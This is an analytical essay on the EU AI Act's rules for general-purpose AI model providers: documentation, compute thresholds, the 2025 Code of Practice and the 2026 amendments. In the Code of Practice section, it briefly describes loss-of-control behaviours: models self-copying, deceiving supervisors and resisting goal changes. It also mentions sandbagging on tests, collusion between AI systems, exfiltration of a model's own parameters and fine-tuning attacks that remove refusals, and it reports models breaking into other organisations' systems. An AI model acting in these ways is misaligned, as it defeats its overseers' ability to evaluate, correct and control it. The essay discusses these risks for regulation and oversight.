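In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes the 2026 amendments, *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the number of parameters, the origin of the data, and the computation and energy used in training. OpenAI withheld much of this information when it released GPT-4, and companies can still withhold it from the public.

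The maker must also give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits well and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the type and origin of the training data and how the maker selected it. The vendor of a CV-screening tool would therefore learn roughly what kinds of text the model was trained on. It might not learn how the maker checked that text for bias, because those methods are on the list for authorities but not the one for customers. The vendor could argue that it needs to know these methods to meet its own obligations, and the maker could reply that they are a trade secret, which the article also protects.

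A maker also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive lets companies copy text and data for analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. The maker has to identify and respect such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data therefore has to object. Axel Voss had wanted companies to ask permission first.

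Finally, the maker must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, using a template from the AI Office. Unlike in Parliament's version, the summary must cover all the content, so the maker need not work out which texts are protected by copyright.

None of these duties requires a model to be safe, accurate or fair. A provider must record its evaluation results, but Article 53 does not prescribe any particular test. A company could train a model on badly biased text and still comply in full if it described the text accurately and respected every copyright reservation.

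The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Providers can follow a Code of Practice to show compliance until official technical standards exist. Those that don't follow the code must satisfy the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

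### The open-source exemption

A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. The maker must also publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

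The duties kept for open models are not ideal for the CV tool's vendor. With an open model, the vendor doesn't know enough about the training data, and the exemption removes the maker's duty to describe that data to customers. The public summary provides only part of the missing information. Keeping the duty to document the data would have been more useful, and the Stanford grades of 2023 suggest that some open developers could have met it.

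The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by giving away a very capable model.

### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

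Article 55 does not require outside testers, so a provider may do the testing itself. The cybersecurity duty makes the most sense for a provider that keeps its model on its own servers, because there is little left to steal once the parameters have been published.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products built on them. If thousands of hiring tools use a model that marks down applicants with foreign names, the bias affects fundamental rights and spreads through many products. But much weaker models can have the same bias, so the provider might argue that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities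 and that Article 55 does not cover it.

### How a model enters the stricter class

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

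Developers usually estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out how to correct the parameter.

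| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.06 per cent |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 per cent |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 per cent |

The two larger examples match Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same totals for those models. Llama 3 70B would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

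Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as the main training run. Suppose Meta had used the 405-billion-parameter model to generate training text for the smaller one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 for the larger model. The larger model would have had to generate about 4.6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens to bring the smaller model's total to 10^25 operations.

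Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model has high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will have them. Because a provider normally chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, it may have to give notice before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that the duty begin when a provider commits resources to the main training run.

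With its notification, the maker can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might argue that the model took a great deal of computation to train but is too limited in what it does to cause harm on that scale. The Commission decides, and if it rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports this reading of the law, under which a model belongs in the stricter class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents systemic risk as the Act separately defines it.

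The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market and the number of end users. The Commission presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model, but this alone does not settle the designation. A maker can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

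*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these rules to a model that works with proteins rather than ordinary text. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. But Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the Commission could designate the model if it judged ESM3's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission would first have to accept that a model for biology performs a wide enough range of tasks to meet the definition of a general-purpose model.

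A model below the threshold can enter the stricter class even without a designation if it matches the most advanced models, and its maker must then notify the Commission. But a company can calculate training compute, such as 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, much more easily than it can decide whether its model matches the most advanced ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore predicts that the threshold will be the cut-off in practice.

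### The company that builds on the model

The vendor of the CV tool is still the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25 makes some companies providers of systems they did not build. As in the 2021 draft, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It now also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

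The 2024 Act largely closes the gap that the 2021 draft left when a personnel manager pasted CVs into a general chatbot. The employer has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose, and would then have all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. Those duties are heavy for a company whose manager did this for one afternoon. The employer might reply that the chatbot's provider decides its intended purpose, and that the employer's own use didn't change it. Either way, the rejected applicants have a much better argument than they would have had under the draft.

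The chatbot's original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but has to help the new one. Since the amendments of 2026, the article has listed what this can include:

- technical documentation
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- access for testing and validation

However, the original provider owes no such help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Like the Council's good-faith exclusion of 2022, this exception can release a company from a duty through one sentence in its terms of use. It is narrower, though, because a model provider keeps its duties under Articles 53 and 55 regardless of its terms. An employer that ignored those terms has no right to the information it would need to comply.

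The vendor that builds its own tool is in a better position, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Lawmakers are unlikely to have had volunteer projects in mind, but on a literal reading, a group that publishes a model for anyone to download must sign an agreement with each vendor that uses it in a high-risk system, even though Article 53 excuses the group from writing documentation for those vendors.

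A company that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't say who is responsible in that case. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests treating the company as a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the CV vendor trains the 70-billion-parameter model once on 5,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP. A third of the original computation is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a million times as much.

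A vendor that cannot get the information it needs can complain to the Commission that the model's maker has broken Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. This improves on the 2021 proposal, under which the vendor had to vouch for the model even though nobody had to tell it anything about it. The vendor still has to find out for itself whether the tool marks down people with foreign names. The maker of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has to disclose the model's limitations, but Article 53 does not oblige it to correct such a fault. The vendor can work around the fault or change supplier. Its own high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

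### Computation as a measure of capability

Erben and colleagues consider training computation the best available indicator of a model's abilities before release. Outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so the heavier duties fall mainly on well-funded companies. But they find that its link to a model's abilities has weakened, partly because developers now rely more on synthetic data and on computation after training. They recommend using a threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

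Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly known models had reached the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. The list includes Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the rules that Mistral had opposed came to apply to models trained with as much compute as its own.

The estimates are rough. When a company discloses too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often infers the computation from test scores, and in trials this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Llama 3 70B at 2 × 10^25, well above the threshold, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. An outsider therefore cannot reliably tell whether a model exceeds the threshold unless its maker discloses more.

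If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the number of models above it will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 such models by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore keep the number down for only a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although its lower and upper scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80.

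Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", which leaves the timing largely to the Commission. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 and regular reviews.

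Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies, it has to rise as the largest models grow. A new model on the scale of GPT-4 would be unremarkable in 2026, yet the Act would still presume it to be among the most advanced. If the threshold is meant to identify models that can do a certain amount of harm, it should probably fall, because better methods let companies reach the same ability with less computation. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Recital 111 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, but does not specify the direction.

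### Computation after training and distillation

A model can also become more capable after training by using more computation when it answers. It can reason at length first, or produce a hundred answers from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act's threshold ignores this computation. In its example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass. A model that does more computation at the time of use might reach the same capability with only 10^24 FLOP of training, and so stay well below the threshold.

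In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. If a 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them, generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes about 4.8 × 10^22, which together are less than a tenth of the threshold. Recital 111 expressly counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, but not the much larger amount used to train the larger model. The small model will not usually perform as well as the larger one, but it may perform far better than one would expect from its own total.

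In principle, the Act addresses both problems. A model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the stricter class however little computation it took to train, and Annex XIII lets the Commission consider test results, autonomy and the tools a model can use. But this works only if someone notices the model. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful first filter for models that may be highly capable, and wants other controls at the time of use. That seems right, because a company cannot know before release how much computation its customers will use for each answer.

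CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the technological neutrality of the original proposal. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Joint Research Centre, which returns to the number of users as an indicator. This indicator has the opposite weakness to computation, since users can't be counted until a model is in use.

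### Providers' assessments and unread output

Providers supply most of the evidence about their own models. They calculate how much computation training used, run the evaluations and judge whether they have reduced the risks enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. The same applies to most high-risk systems, including the CV tool.

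The Commission can check some of this. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes regular technical talks between the AI Office and the makers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to a model for its own evaluations. This is a reasonable way to check a few companies, but much less convincing for 165 models. It also does little for models below the threshold, whose makers have no duty to assess risks and so may have only documents for the Commission to check.

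None of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 requires a person to examine a model's output before it reaches anyone. Adversarial testing comes closest, because testers read a sample of answers to find out how often the model fails. They might learn that a model invents facts in 2 per cent of news articles, but neither they nor a publisher that posts the model's articles unread would know which of those articles contain invented facts.

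The model's provider is poorly placed to check its output, because it cannot read millions of answers a day and does not know the facts of a local court case or the requirements of a vacancy. The publisher and the employer are better placed to check, but the Act requires little of them. The employer must ensure human oversight of the CV tool but does not need a person to review each application. The publisher of the automated news site must at most label some of its articles under Article 50.

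## The 2025 Code of Practice and guidelines for model providers

Articles 53 and 55 set duties for model providers but leave out most of the detail. For example, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it with state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not name any. Such methods can go out of date within a year, and amending an EU law usually takes longer. Lawmakers therefore left the detail to a Code of Practice, which experts could write with companies and revise more easily. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes it as "co-regulatory", meaning that public authorities and industry work out the rules together. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and, on 18 July, guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover.

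### The drafting

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code in four working groups. Rishi Bommasani, who had graded model makers against Parliament's draft of the AI Act in 2023, was vice-chair for transparency. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, each chaired one of the three groups on safety and security. More than 1,000 model makers, academics, rightsholders and others contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

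The chairs had little time to draft the code. They published a first draft in November 2024 and asked for comments by 28 November. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 19 December, describes the text as a work in progress. A third draft followed in March 2025. The final version was due in May but came two months late, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, and only three weeks before the duties began.

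The chairs dropped key performance indicators from the third draft. These would have made it easier to measure whether companies were keeping their commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the chairs strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This gave companies more freedom to choose their methods but made their compliance harder to compare. The final text reduced the safety commitments from 16 to 10, partly by merging them. EPRS (2025), Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the Code, 32 of them in the safety and security chapter.

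### Transparency

The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. Each item on the form is marked as information for the AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers. Signatories must also publish contact details for requests and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

The chapter's most useful addition for the vendor of a CV-screening tool is a 14-day deadline. The model's maker has to provide any further information the vendor needs to understand the model or comply with the Act within that time, except in exceptional circumstances. The maker can still cite trade secrets, for instance when the vendor asks about checks for bias, and the chapter has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

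### Copyright

The copyright chapter requires signatories to describe their copyright policy in a single document. Their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, may not bypass paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers may read. A newspaper can therefore stop signatories' crawlers from collecting its articles for training by adding a few lines to that file.

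Signatories also have to respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, but the chapter does not list them. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission began consulting on these opt-outs in December 2025.

The drafters made some of these measures stricter and others weaker. The first draft required companies to make sure that opting out did not make a website harder to find in search engines, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024). In the final text, signatories that run a search engine are only "encouraged" to prevent this. A newspaper that depends on search traffic might therefore hesitate to opt out.

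Lawyers at the firm William Fry objected to another change. The drafters had removed a proposed measure for companies to check the sources of copyrighted material in data they acquire from others. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports the lawyers' view that unlawful content could now enter training data unnoticed. Rightsholders can still sue, but they first have to find out that a purchased dataset contained their work.

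Other changes favoured rightsholders. An earlier draft required only reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites. The final version requires signatories to exclude them, but only if courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised them as persistent commercial infringers. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft also required only reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works so thoroughly that it "repeatedly" reproduces them. Signatories must now have technical safeguards to prevent their models from producing infringing copies.

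COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, welcomed the code's treatment of open-source models. Other signatories must forbid copyright infringement in their terms of use, but a free licence could not contain such a ban, so providers of open-source models only have to warn users against infringement.

A company that follows the whole chapter may still break copyright law. The recitals state this explicitly, and the courts have the last word.

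### Safety and security: the framework and the four risks

The third chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with a statement by the chapter's chairs, who assumed while drafting that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and reassess the framework at least once a year. Many companies already had such documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared published documents from more than a dozen companies with the safety measures in the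 Code's third draft, without judging whether the companies complied.

Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This might happen because a model copies itself, deceives the people supervising it, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own. Under this definition, people who aren't watching a model still have control if they can intervene. For example, a news site that publishes AI articles unread has not lost control, because the publisher can turn the system off at any time.

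The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is one of the examples it must consider, but it may still conclude that bias in its model is not a systemic risk.

The Code lists factors that can create systemic risk, including a model's tendency to invent facts and the level of human oversight. A provider therefore has some reason to consider what happens when nobody reads its model's output. The Code also lists the ability to learn new tasks and collusion with other AI systems, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers closely related to the problems of AI agents.

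### Acceptable risk, tests and outside evaluators

The Code has each company define its own measurable risk tiers and does not set a maximum level of risk. The tiers are based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that can break into a small, poorly defended network, and the next might cover models that can break into a large, well-defended one. The company must explain which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

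If the risk is too high, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable. Because companies set their own limits for acceptable risk, two of them could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but the Code sets no common limit for it to apply.

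The tests must show the full extent of a model's abilities. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model, so they need access to a version with few or no safeguards. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

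Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. This requirement goes further than Article 55 and restores part of what Parliament had wanted in early 2023. A company may proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It also doesn't need them for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model released before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, if the company knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

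After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company largely chooses its own safeguards. The chapter's examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, releasing it gradually and filtering its output. Output filtering is automatic, and no measure in the chapter requires a person to read an answer before it reaches anyone else.

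The security measures must protect the model's parameters from theft, including theft by employees or by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company does not have to protect a model in this way if a more capable one is already available for download.

### Reports to the AI Office

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company has to justify the release, describe what would undermine that justification and include all relevant test results. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only favourable ones. The company normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

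The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. A company given the extra time first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

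The company also has to decide who is responsible for risk at each level of the organisation. In a large company, for instance, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) added a detailed checklist for this part of the Code, which the Commission thought most needed clarification.

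For serious incidents, the Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage | 5 days |
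| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and tell customers how to report incidents. Even so, a company may hear late, or never, about harm caused by a product that someone else built on its model.

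### The guidelines: what counts as a general-purpose model

The guidelines supplement the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model with an indicative test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as typical of the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold (6 × 1 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^23). With much less data it would fall below the threshold, even though recital 98 suggests that a model with a billion parameters may be general enough to count as general-purpose.

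The compute threshold is only a guide. A model above it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be general enough. PYMNTS gives the example of a model that only turns speech into text, which is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

### The guidelines: modified models

The one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model is only a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It adds that the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's computation.

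Suppose a news publisher takes a model with 8 billion parameters that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The publisher trains it once more on an archive of 2 million articles, each 1,000 tokens long.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10^23 ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Publisher's training | 6 × 8 billion × 2 billion | 9.6 × 10^19 |

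Training on the whole archive once takes the publisher to 0.04 per cent of the threshold, so it does not become a model provider.

A company that cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The publisher would reach the lower threshold after about 350 passes through its archive, so it would face a stricter test if it knew less about the model.

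A company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's original maker. When the original maker trains its model further, the result is still the same model under the guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small changes should not bring the full set of duties.

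This is sensible for the publisher, but computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The Code requires safeguards to withstand "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone removes a model's refusals with a little extra training. Such an attack could increase systemic risk considerably while using a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission could still call that a significant change, because the one-third test is only indicative, but a company that relied on the threshold alone would conclude that it had no duties.

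### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had feared binding rules in 2023. Anthropic has also signed. TechInformed noted that the list contained no Chinese companies.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Kaplan had a point about some measures, since the Code's provisions on outside evaluators and on safeguards against copyright infringement in a model's output do not appear in the wording of Articles 53 and 55.

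Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company supported the Code's work on safety but called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation.

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the Code of Practice in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight names, none of them a major model developer, were missing from the September list, and one was new.

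### What signing changes

Meta and xAI have the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed the full Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU releases final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) warns that companies that choose another way may face closer scrutiny.

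*Regulating AI Agents* describes this advantage as a presumption of conformity. This is a slight overstatement, because the Act gives that presumption to companies that follow official European standards. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

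The Code may also affect companies in practice even if they never signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concluded from the AI Office's first requests for information that it expects companies to have signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If this is right, Kaplan's objection is stronger, because Meta would have to match measures it thinks go beyond the law.

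### Compliance and revision

There is little public evidence of how well signatories have complied, because they send their full frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measure. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, and both have signed the Code.

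The researchers thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent suggests that even the best published framework left out much of what is normal in older industries. It does not mean that Anthropic met a third of the Code, because the researchers used their own criteria.

By November 2026, critics were more worried about whether anyone could check what companies report. The Future Society and other groups pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to enforce the Code fully. The chairs of the safety chapter had anticipated part of this problem in July 2025, when they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

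The Commission had not revised the Code by September 2026, when its website still offered the July 2025 text. Its FAQ on the guidelines also gives the original 10^23 and one-third tests. The chairs had asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. With a two-year interval, the first review would be due in July 2027.

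## Amendment and first enforcement, November 2025 to December 2026

The Commission proposed its first amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, when the duties of model providers had applied for less than four months and the high-risk duties had not yet begun. In June 2026, Parliament and the Council passed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, including human oversight, but barely changed the duties of model providers. The Commission's power to enforce the model providers' duties began on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. By 6 December, the Commission had sent both companies several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine against any model provider.

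### From the proposal to the final law

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were delayed because the technical standards on how to comply were late and many national supervisory authorities were set up late. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin soon after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, although the duties could still begin before the standards exist.

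Parliament also resisted two of the Commission's cuts. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to make sure its staff understood AI well enough for their work. The Commission wanted to replace this with encouragement from governments. The European Parliament's position of March 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, kept a duty on companies. The final article requires them to "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level. This matters for human checks, because a recruiter who has never heard of automation bias is unlikely to notice when a CV-screening tool goes wrong. Under the new wording, an employer that offered its recruiters one short online course could probably say it had complied.

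The second cut concerned systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk class, which the Act allows if a system has a use listed in Annex III but poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register these systems in the EU database. Parliament objected that authorities and the public need to know about them, and the final law keeps a shorter form of registration. Without it, authorities would have had trouble finding out which companies had exempted their systems.

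Two parliamentary committees approved the draft on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, then under the Cypriot presidency, reached a deal early on 7 May, and the committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4 (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). Support was weaker in the full Parliament, which passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). By comparison, 49 members abstained on the AI Act itself in 2024.

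Ministers adopted the text on 29 June. The Council's press release, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence*, called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". The text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the old timetable, the high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

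### Human oversight from December 2027

The high-risk duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 16 months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a year later than first planned. Until 2 December 2027, an employer whose CV-screening tool rejects applicants overnight has no duty under the AI Act to have anyone supervise it.

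The vendor of the CV tool also has to wait for the rules that require a model's maker to help the provider of a high-risk system. These rules are in the same chapter of the Act and start on the same dates. The Omnibus strengthened them by allowing fines for suppliers that break them. Until they start, the vendor can rely only on the information that Article 53 already requires the model's maker to provide.

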